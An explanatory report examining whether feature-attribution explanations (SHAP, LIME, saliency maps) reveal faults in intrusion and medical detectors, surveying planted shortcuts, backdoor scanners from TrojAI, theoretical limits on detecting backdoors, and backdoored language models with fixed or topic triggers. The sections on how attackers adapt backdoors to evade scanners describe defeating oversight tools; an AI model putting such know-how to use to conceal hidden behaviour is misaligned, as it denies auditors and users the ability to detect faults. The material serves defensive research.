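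TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures the influence of a concept that a person has chosen, such as "scanning". An analyst collects examples of the concept and a set of random events. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the detector, which gives a direction v that points from random events towards scanning. If g is the gradient of the attack score with respect to those activations, the product g · v is positive when a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of attack events for which g · v is positive, so it describes attacks in general and doesn't explain any single alarm. TCAV also can't reveal that the detector relies on a shortcut unless someone has collected examples of that shortcut.

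Software can explain a detector's output without attribution by showing similar past events. It compares the detector's internal representation of the new event with those of past events and returns the nearest ones, with their labels. Nadeem and colleagues list nearest neighbours and prototypes (typical cases of a class) among the forms of explanation that security researchers have used. An analyst can learn a lot from seeing that an alarm resembles last month's backup job. But a list of neighbours doesn't show which features made the events similar, and representations from a different layer of the network may give different neighbours.

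### Baselines and impossible traffic

A method that removes a feature has to replace it with some baseline value, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. In the failed-login example, a baseline of zero gives the logins an attribution of 0.8. If a misconfigured service routinely causes ten failed logins, the developer might choose ten as the baseline instead. The score is already 0.8 with ten failed logins, so the attribution is zero. Both attributions are correct, but an analyst needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

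For medical images, developers often use a black image as the baseline. The factor (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) is then zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assigns those pixels zero attribution even if the detector responds to a dark area in a lung.

LIME and KernelSHAP can also create altered inputs that are impossible in real traffic. The longest packet in a connection is never shorter than the average packet, and only TCP connections have TCP flags, but changing features independently can break both rules. The detector still returns a score for these inputs, but nothing in its training determined what that score should be.

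El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, modified LIME so that its altered events obeyed rules like these, and compared it with ordinary LIME on 12 combinations of detector and dataset. In six combinations, ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run, but the modified version's average overlap between runs was only 0.575, where 1 means identical sets. A measure of faithfulness also changed sign in five of the 12 combinations.

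The experiment doesn't establish which version is more faithful, because the modified version also drew its samples differently and the faithfulness measure replaced features with their averages, which may itself create impossible events. But a developer who saw only the ordinary results would have taken the perfect repeatability as a good sign, even though it depended on how LIME built its samples.

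### Variation between runs and between models

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same alarm can give a different explanation. *Extending XReason* (2025) reports tests on intrusion data in which LIME never produced the same scores and rankings twice. Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the draws) would make the output repeatable, but the explanation would still depend on one arbitrary set of copies. Drawing more copies in each run reduces the variation between runs.

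SHAP forces its shares to add up to the rise in the score. They did so almost exactly in all 3,240 cases in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, but that agreement doesn't show whether the shares are stable.

Small differences between events can also change the explanation. Tolay changed nine traffic measurements very slightly, kept only the changes that left the verdict unchanged and the detector's confidence nearly unchanged, and compared the TreeSHAP explanations before and after. For two types of detector, the five most important features typically stayed the same. For the third, which had the best overall accuracy, one of the five typically changed. An analyst might therefore see different reasons for two nearly identical alarms.

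Retraining can change an explanation even more when features are correlated. During a port scan, the number of connections and the number of packets rise together, so a detector could rely on either and work equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can include every feature, be faithful to each model and be stable under retraining all at once. If two features are interchangeable, their order can flip in half of all retrainings. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

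Averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models makes the ranking stable and ranks interchangeable features equally. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features help detect port scans in general. But the security centre runs one model, and if that model relies entirely on the number of packets, the equal ranking is wrong for it.

### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same verdict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. The data scientists cared whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order, pushing the verdict in the same direction.

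The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). But LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top image regions, and some gradient methods consistently agreed with each other.

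Security detectors show the same pattern. Bhusal and colleagues explained a detector's alarm about a sequence of ten log entries. Three methods ranked the first entry, a routine message about receiving data, as the most important, while others counted it as evidence against an alarm. A security expert who read the results thought that entry should not have featured at all. Another expert, considering a detector of malicious PDF files with 99.6% accuracy, wanted to use only the methods that ranked the position of images highest, because this matched the expert's knowledge of malware. Choosing the most plausible explanation in this way would hide any shortcut the detector had learned.

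Data scientists don't seem to have a better way to settle disagreements between explanation methods. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses described either using arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree and still both be correct, because they measure different things. With 20 failed logins, the gradient is zero because a small change in the count would not change the detector's score, while the integrated gradient is 0.8 because it measures how much the failed logins contribute to the score relative to a baseline. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct, since LIME and KernelSHAP probe the detector in similar ways and can share the same errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, but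 does not address which explanations are right. An analyst would then see fewer contradictions without knowing whether the explanations had become more faithful to the detector.

Measuring faithfulness directly might seem to settle the matter. A common test replaces the highest-ranked features with average values and checks whether the score falls as the attributions would suggest. But the results don't add up to a consistent ranking of methods:

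- In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), DeepLIFT was more faithful than SHAP on 2,000 alerts.
- In the tests by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, SHAP was more faithful than DeepLIFT for neural networks. Integrated gradients came between the two, but fell behind DeepLIFT once the researchers adapted the methods to the rules of network traffic.

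The two studies used different detectors and data, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. They do mean that a developer cannot choose a method for a new detector from published scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, also warns that tests that remove features are severely limited as measures of faithfulness.

Other tests do not measure what an analyst needs to know. *Extending XReason* compared SHAP and LIME with formal explanations, which use logic to find a smallest set of features that guarantees the verdict. The rankings correlated weakly (averages of 0.14 and 0.18), but this does not show that SHAP and LIME are wrong, because they estimate a feature's share of a score rather than whether it belongs to such a set. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP missed some features that logic-based explanations had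 identified and that matter in known attacks. Missing them would be an error if the detector relied on them, but their role in attacks cannot show that it did.

Retraining a detector without a feature can mislead in the opposite way. One of Tolay's detectors gave high importance to a feature called "Number", but a version trained without it performed almost exactly as well. The original detector may well have relied on "Number", and the retrained one learned to use other features that carry the same information.

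### Heatmaps of an untrained network

A much simpler test can rule out some methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that explained its classifications should change completely.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, and from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM, stayed practically the same. The unchanged heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Such a heatmap can look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

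After randomisation, the positive and negative values from integrated gradients no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Someone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation heatmaps changed somewhat but still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image.

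A heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the most extreme fault possible, so it is unlikely to reveal a subtler one. Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as necessary but not sufficient. A heatmap might change completely when every weight is random and still look normal when the detector relies on a hospital's name in the corner of the X-ray. Researchers need to plant faults like this to find out whether the heatmap reveals them.

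Later work has made failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that good attributions should depend on the model's weights, but argues that methods can fail the test for other reasons. One is that the original experiments partly ignored whether attributions were positive or negative. A failure is no longer conclusive, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to ask for evidence before it relies on a method's heatmaps.

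### What attributions cannot reveal

Even an attribution that the software has computed perfectly can leave open what an operator most wants to know. In the Shapley example, the unusual port had a share of 0.25. Suppose that a second detector gives these scores instead:

| | Ordinary port | Unusual port |
|---|---|---|
| Few failed logins | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Many failed logins | 0.65 | 0.9 |

The shares are again 0.55 and 0.25, so the analyst sees the same explanation. But if the attacker had used an ordinary port, the first detector's score would have been 0.5 and the second's 0.65. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the attacker would have evaded the first detector but not the second.

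Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the difference between the score and the average score over the baseline. (This is a different property from the completeness in Caraker and colleagues' theorem.)
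- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with at least part of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. It further assumes that the type of model can combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size usually can.

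Now suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two possibilities, for example that the score rises with the feature near this input or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the same for the second, each taken for the model on which the person does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves exactly 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

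The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it only further away, where it still affects the baseline. These distant changes can set the feature's attribution to any value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have identical attributions.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanations might be more reliable on real detectors. The researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets involved security, and the features in the image tests were single pixels, so the results provide little evidence about heatmaps of larger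 regions.

Despite the theorem, all these methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for a small enough change to the input. Developers may also be able to show that their detector belongs to a more restricted type, to which the theorem doesn't apply. SHAP still divides the score among the features as designed, but a share of zero doesn't prove that the detector ignores that feature.

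Anyone who can run the detector can also change the feature and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many trials this takes if the score cannot change faster than a known rate L. With n random trials within a range δ, the probability of catching an effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L, the maximum rate at which the detector's score can change, is 1, five trials have a 92% probability of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. A detector whose score can change 100 times as fast needs about 575 trials for a 90% probability. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features in combination takes roughly 20,000 even at the slower rate. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether a detector relies on the source address, but not for finding an unknown combination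 of features that triggers a backdoor.

### Making explanations more stable

All of these problems can arise by accident. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the finding that people can also alter explanations deliberately without changing the model's verdicts. The usual defence is to make explanations more stable, so that small changes to an input affect them less.

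One approach is to smooth the explanation, as SmoothGrad does by averaging over noisy copies of the input. Another is to smooth the model by replacing the sharp corners in its internal functions with curves. A small change Δx in the input changes the gradient by approximately H × Δx, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, so a model with smaller second derivatives has steadier gradients.

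Tang and colleagues instead trained a model to keep its output constant when an input moves at right angles to its explanation. If the score changes in only one direction around an input, the gradient keeps pointing in that direction. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, they tried to suppress the most important pixels in the explanations. At the largest changes they allowed, the original and altered explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the new training, compared with 0.54 for a smoothed model without it. The classifier's accuracy was 87.0% at this setting and 88.4% at the mildest one.

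These figures come from tests on a single dataset of simple images, so they may not hold for a new attack or a real detector. A guarantee requires a mathematical bound. If H can stretch a change by at most a factor M anywhere within a distance r of the input, a change smaller than r can move the gradient by at most M × r. For a large network, a provable value of M may be too big to be useful.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if an explanation method evaluates intrusion detectors only on events that obey the declared rules of network traffic, two detectors that respond identically to all such events will have identical explanations. Changing how a detector responds to events that break the rules therefore cannot disguise how it treats events that obey them. However, the rules may admit events that no real network would produce. The researchers' versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT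 also don't ensure that every calculation obeys the rules. The researchers did not test any of their versions against attackers who target the explanations.

Stability is also not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Guided backpropagation produced some of the most stable heatmaps in the randomisation tests because they barely depended on what the network had learned. If a small change to an event alters which features drive the verdict, as a backdoor's trigger can, a faithful explanation has to change too.

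## Whether a hidden fault appears in the explanation

An attribution describes how a detector behaves on one input and on the altered copies that the method scores. A fault that affects none of those inputs cannot appear in even a perfectly faithful attribution.

### Faults outside the inspected inputs

The intrusion detector in the Shapley example gave a score of 0.9 to an event with many failed logins and an unusual port, and those two features had shares of 0.55 and 0.25. Suppose that an event can also contain a marker, some sequence of bytes that almost never occurs in ordinary traffic. Detector A ignores the marker. Detector B has a backdoor that lowers the score of any event with the marker to 0.05:

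| Failed logins | Port | Score from A, and from B without the marker | Score from B with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Few | Unusual | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Many | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Many | Unusual | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Neither the event that raised the alarm nor the baseline contains the marker, so SHAP never scores an input that does. Both detectors get the same explanation: 0.55 for the failed logins, 0.25 for the port and zero for the marker. The explanation is faithful even for B, because the backdoor did not affect this verdict.

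The same holds for any method that works only from a detector's scores. Let Q be the set of inputs that the method scores in order to explain an event. If two detectors f and g satisfy

f(z) = g(z) for every z in Q

then they get the same explanation. (For methods that use gradients, the detectors also have to agree in the immediate surroundings of each point.) The likelihood ratio for such a fault is exactly 1, and a thousand more explanations won't change it unless one of them involves the marker. Grad-CAM, TCAV and similar examples are exceptions because they use the network's activations, which may differ between A and B even where the scores agree. But an analyst who sees only B's explanation has nothing to compare it with.

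An attribution can reveal the backdoor once the marker is among the scored inputs. If an event with many failed logins, an unusual port and the marker reached B, SHAP would give the marker a share of −0.40, larger in size than either of the others. But B's score for that event is 0.05, so it raises no alarm and nobody reads the explanation. A developer who already suspected the marker could instead put it in the baseline, and its absence would then account for 0.40 of the original alarm's score. If the baseline were a random sample of traffic in which one event in 10,000 had the marker, the share for its absence would shrink to about 0.00004.

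In theory, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when detection is possible. They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a trigger and almost nowhere else, and a defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger drawn at random.

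Under that condition, a defence exists for any class of functions simple enough to learn from examples. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs, trains a copy on the results, and checks whether the copy agrees with the original on the input in question. The random inputs almost certainly miss the trigger, so a disagreement exposes it. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is provably no efficient defence for circuits in general, a class broad enough to include large neural networks.

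Real shortcuts and backdoors are usually less isolated than the fault in detector B. Training on altered data tends to change a model's behaviour in other places too, and explanations might show those changes. Researchers have tested this by planting faults.

### A hospital tag in X-rays of hands

After leading the work on the randomisation tests, Adebayo worked with Muelly and colleagues on *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which planted shortcuts in image classifiers. One task was to sort X-rays of hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of the pre-puberty group, so that a network could recognise the group from the tag alone. In other versions the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers also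 used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network had really learned the shortcut, they measured its spurious score. For a signal c that goes with class j, this is

P[ f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

The researchers added the tag to untagged images that the network had not classified as pre-puberty, then counted how often its answer changed to pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if the corresponding rate was below 10% for every class and all three signals.

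They then used three measures, each of which compares two heatmaps of the same image:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | The method shows the shortcut to someone who looks at a tagged image |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and the sound network's heatmaps of an untagged image | Someone who sees only untagged images gets no warning |
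| False alarm | The sound and the faulty network's heatmaps of a tagged image | A sound network can look as if it relied on the tag |

A variant of the false alarm measure compares the sound network's heatmap with the ideal one. All the scores use an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the X-rays of hands, the scores were these:

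| Method | Known signal: tag | Sound network against the ideal heatmap | Cause for concern: tag | Known signal: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it considerably when the network ignored it (second column of scores). The main false alarm measure was similar, at 0.51 to 0.68. On the photographs of dogs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal heatmap for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted in such a heatmap could not have told whether the network used it.

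Guided backpropagation scored highest for marking the known signal, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it also scored highest for marking a tag that the network ignored. It barely responded to the network's weights in the randomisation tests and tended to trace outlines, which are strong in a tag with bold letters.

The absolute size of these scores is hard to interpret. Two heatmaps that are mostly dark can resemble each other for that reason alone. The researchers calibrated their scale with random noise and natural photographs, which aren't mostly dark, so comparing columns is safer than relying on any single score.

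The blurred background was harder to find. Known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and the paper concludes that the methods missed it. An appendix table lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference, so this result is less certain than the one for the tag. A heatmap also shows only where a network responds, not what it responds to, so even if one marked the whole background, a radiologist could not tell from it that the blur was the reason.

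Someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag, and who has tagged images, can use a heatmap to check whether the tag is highlighted, provided the heatmap explains the score for the right class. But they can also test the suspicion directly by adding the tag to some images, which is how Adebayo and colleagues computed the spurious score.

Other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, which measures the influence of a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. When they tested only for medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks. A related method, which finds concepts itself by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripes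 and the blur.

The researchers also ranked training images by how much each had influenced a prediction. When they explained an image containing a known shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the shortcut if the network was faulty than if it was sound. But the faulty network's rankings also scored better on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. Anyone who relied on that check would have trusted the faulty network more than the sound one.

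### Low similarity without a warning

The cause-for-concern scores for the tag don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that heatmaps give no warning. A high score was supposed to mean that they give none, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored only 0.32 to 0.42 on all three tasks, which is roughly "weak" on the paper's own scale. The faulty and sound networks therefore produced noticeably different heatmaps even for images without a tag. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly supports the conclusion.

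The paper doesn't report how similar the heatmaps of two sound networks are. Retraining alone can change an explanation considerably, so two sound networks might also score about 0.37, in which case the low scores would not be due to the tag. If two sound networks typically scored 0.8, a faulty one would stand out. The researchers could have made this comparison, because they trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points.

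The conclusion may still be right for practical purposes. A hospital that buys one detector has no fault-free version whose heatmaps it can compare, and an unfamiliar heatmap isn't obviously wrong. In the paper's experiment with people, participants who had not heard about the shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the methods. The scores don't rule out that untagged images carry traces of the fault that software could detect if it had enough sound and faulty networks to compare.

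### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Backdoors provide a cleaner test than shortcuts because the researcher knows which part of the image triggered the behaviour. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a small picture, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog, and these worked on 92% to 98% of images. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by only 2.9 percentage points.

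The researchers took 100 images that already contained a trigger picture, applied 16 attribution methods to two trojaned networks, and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the trigger's true position. They ran the same test on an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. By this measure, a method that does no better than the edge detector adds no information about the network.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The paper does not report an improvement for any of the other ten methods, which include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP.

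This test was easy in that the trigger was in every image and covered about 8% of the original picture, but the scoring was strict. A heatmap had to mark the whole trigger evenly to correlate well, so one that marked only the smiley's eyes would score badly, although a person might notice them at once. That may partly explain why these results look worse than the known-signal scores for the hospital tag. Occlusion may also have done well partly because the triggers were compact patches, which suit it. Casper and colleagues warn that it works poorly on very small features, large ones and combinations of several.

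### Building a suspicious feature from scratch

An attribution needs an input that triggers the fault, but feature synthesis constructs its own input to produce a chosen output. The software starts with random noise or a random image and changes it step by step to raise the network's score for one class, such as "bullfrog". Without restrictions, this usually produces meaningless patterns, so each method requires the result to be, for instance, small, smooth or similar to a natural picture. If the network has a backdoor for that class, the result may resemble the trigger.

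Casper and colleagues compared nine such methods, including two of their own. One of those two searches a large collection of natural images for ones that the network represents internally much as it does the synthetic patterns. People can name what these images show, whereas the synthetic patterns often look like nothing in particular.

The best methods gave people useful clues without any example of the trigger, but participants using them still picked the correct trigger from eight options less than half the time. Guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time. No method worked for backdoors that responded to the style of a whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. Using all the methods together gave the best results, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

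A real auditor would have a harder job than this test posed. The researchers gave each method the class that the backdoor produced, and where a backdoor affected images of only one class, they supplied images of that class. Someone with an unfamiliar network might have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes and then judge the results without a list of options. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

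*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI research programme, describes a later tool designed to make the results easier to read. The tool constructs a trigger, then uses one model to describe it in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. For a clownfish trigger, the description named a clownfish and 92% of people recognised the picture. For the elephant-skin trigger, the description mentioned a plate of food with a banana, and 5% recognised the picture. The redrawing step creates another risk because it makes the picture look natural whether or not the tool has found the trigger. A clear picture can therefore show the wrong trigger.

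### Scanning the whole model

TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA launched in 2019, moved further away from explaining individual verdicts. Research teams wrote scanners, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The organisers trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, gave the teams some that were labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept others on a closed server for testing. The scanners fell into two main groups.

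Weight analysis examines only the model's weights. A typical scanner computes statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the extremes and the eigenvalues, and feeds them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. The reason this works is sometimes simple. If a trigger makes the model assign any image to class t, the last layer has to map a much wider range of internal features to t than to other classes. The weights leading to t then often have an unusually large sum. A scanner can calculate this sum for every class and test whether one is an outlier.

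Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself, much as feature synthesis does. For a class t, the scanner looks for a mask m (the area to change) and a pattern p (what to put there) that together minimise

L( f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t ) + λ × size(m)

The first term is small when the model classifies images x with the pattern as class t. The second penalises large masks, because a scanner that can change the whole image can turn any image into a cat. If a tiny patch turns almost every image into a cat, while every other class needs a large patch, the model probably has a backdoor.

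TrojAI scored scanners by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a scanner gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The table shows the best results Reese and colleagues list for each approach in five of the test rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
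|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, which locate things in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic detectors (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models (2024) | not listed | 1.00 |

Neither approach is best in every case, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt a scanner from one type of model to another. The poor results for network traffic matter most for a security centre, because those detectors did a similar job to the intrusion detector in the examples above. They classified traffic as harmless or as communication between hacked computers and their controller.

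A rough calculation shows how the scanner's AUC affects how much a pass should raise confidence. It assumes that the scores for clean and backdoored models follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that the organisation sets the threshold halfway between them. With an AUC of 0.99, 95% of clean models and 5% of backdoored ones would pass, a likelihood ratio of 19. An organisation that was 95% confident that its detector was clean would be 99.7% confident after a pass. With an AUC of 0.71, about 65% of clean models and 35% of backdoored ones would pass, a ratio of 1.9, and confidence would rise only to 97.3%.

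Weight analysis is fast, but it needs many known clean and backdoored models of the same type, and it becomes less accurate as models grow, because a large network has more room to spread small changes. It also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, without showing what the trigger is. Trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger that anyone can test, which is much stronger evidence. But it assumes that the trigger is fairly small and consistent, and it can be extremely slow. Some existing scanners would have taken an average of 50 hours per object detector when the programme allowed ten minutes, though one team's faster search reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

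How easily a scanner finds a backdoor depends partly on how carefully the attacker made it. One TrojAI team showed mathematically that it depends on how much the altered model's behaviour differs from a clean model's. The difference grows if imprecise versions of the trigger also work, or if the backdoor changes the model's answers on inputs without any trigger. Researchers in the programme also showed that an attacker can adapt a backdoor to evade gradient-based trigger inversion and still work. A scanner's results on ordinary planted backdoors are therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform against an attacker who knows which scanner the defender will use.

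### Attribution patterns as evidence

Several TrojAI scanners used attributions, with much better results than the tests on individual heatmaps would suggest. In the method Reese and colleagues describe, the scanner computes attributions for many models known to be clean or backdoored, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then applies the classifier to new models. For detectors of malicious PDF files, this method reached an AUC of up to 0.99. The triggers in that round consisted of features that already mattered a great deal to clean detectors, so the result may not carry over to triggers made of features that matter little to them.

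An experiment with simulated agents is especially relevant because the scanner had no access to the trigger. The agents had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava, and those with a backdoor headed for the lava when a trigger appeared. The scanner used only ordinary scenes to calculate attributions, which measure how small changes in an agent's observations would affect its choice of action. In an example from the report, the clean agent's attributions include negative values that steer it away from the lava, while the backdoored agent's do not. The scanner's AUC was 0.99, and it was still 0.98 in new environments to which the team had not adapted it.

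Training the agents to enter the lava under one condition also weakened their general aversion to it, so the backdoored agents differed from clean ones even in ordinary scenes. An attacker who avoided such side effects would leave less for the scanner to find. Detectors A and B agreed exactly on every event without the marker, so what the scanner found does not contradict the argument about them.

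The experiment is also relevant to the puzzling scores for the hospital tag. A faulty model's attributions can differ from a sound model's on ordinary inputs, and software trained on many labelled models can use the difference to tell them apart. An operator looking at one explanation from one detector is much less able to do so. In the lava example, the sign of the fault was something missing from the attributions, which nobody would notice without knowing what a clean agent's attributions look like.

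Reese and colleagues also note that attributions such as integrated gradients depend heavily on the baseline, so a scanner that works with one baseline may fail with another. They add that triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in attributions for tasks such as locating objects in an image.

### Faults that nobody planted

The programme aimed to detect sabotage, but its scanners also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Models learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and these shortcuts can act much like triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans", and attackers can exploit them in the same way as planted ones.

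For someone looking for sabotage, such findings are false alarms. One team reduced them by comparing each candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. The scanner first finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between images of, say, dogs and cats, makes the model confuse them. It then does the same for images of dogs with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably just contains features typical of cats, and the scanner discards it. This check raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

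A hospital has less reason to discard them. If a small mark in the corner of an X-ray reverses a diagnosis, patients are at risk whether the cause is sabotage or careless data collection. The cause matters more for deciding whether to trust the supplier, and a scanner can't determine intent. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the programme's methods could also help find and fix accidental flaws. But a high AUC for planted backdoors does not show how many accidental faults a scanner would miss, because nobody has a complete list of such faults.

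### Large language models

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models, yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. What the scanners had to find explains much of this apparent contradiction.

The backdoored models in that round were versions of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters, trained to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response. One of the winning scanners, BAIT, searches for the response rather than the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it has been trained to give a particular response, supplying the first token makes the second very likely, then the third, and so on. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.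 In a wider test on 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team had adapted.

This works only if the backdoor produces a particular text. If a backdoor made a model write subtly insecure code, or dismiss a certain kind of alert in different words each time, there would be no single sentence to find. Researchers have also built backdoors triggered by a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request. There are then far too many possible inputs to search.

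Even fixed trigger phrases can be hard to detect if the backdoor works only some of the time. The organisers ran the four best scanners, which all had a perfect AUC in the original test, on 12 backdoored models excluded from that test because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the weakest scanner was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models that answered questions about a text, switching to less reliable triggers lowered the AUC of most scanners by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

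In another TrojAI experiment, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to recognise when a backdoor's planted behaviour was occurring. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors that produced their text immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those that could produce it anywhere later. But training each probe required examples of its backdoor in action. Like the heatmaps of the hospital tag, the probes showed that a known fault leaves a visible trace, but finding a fault that nobody has seen is much harder.

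## Whether people can tell a faulty detector from a sound one

Even when an explanation shows signs of a fault, someone has to notice them and understand what they mean. Before a hospital uses a detector, a person usually has to decide whether it is good enough and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it. Researchers have studied this decision by showing people models with planted faults and asking them to assess the models.

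### Wolves, huskies and snow

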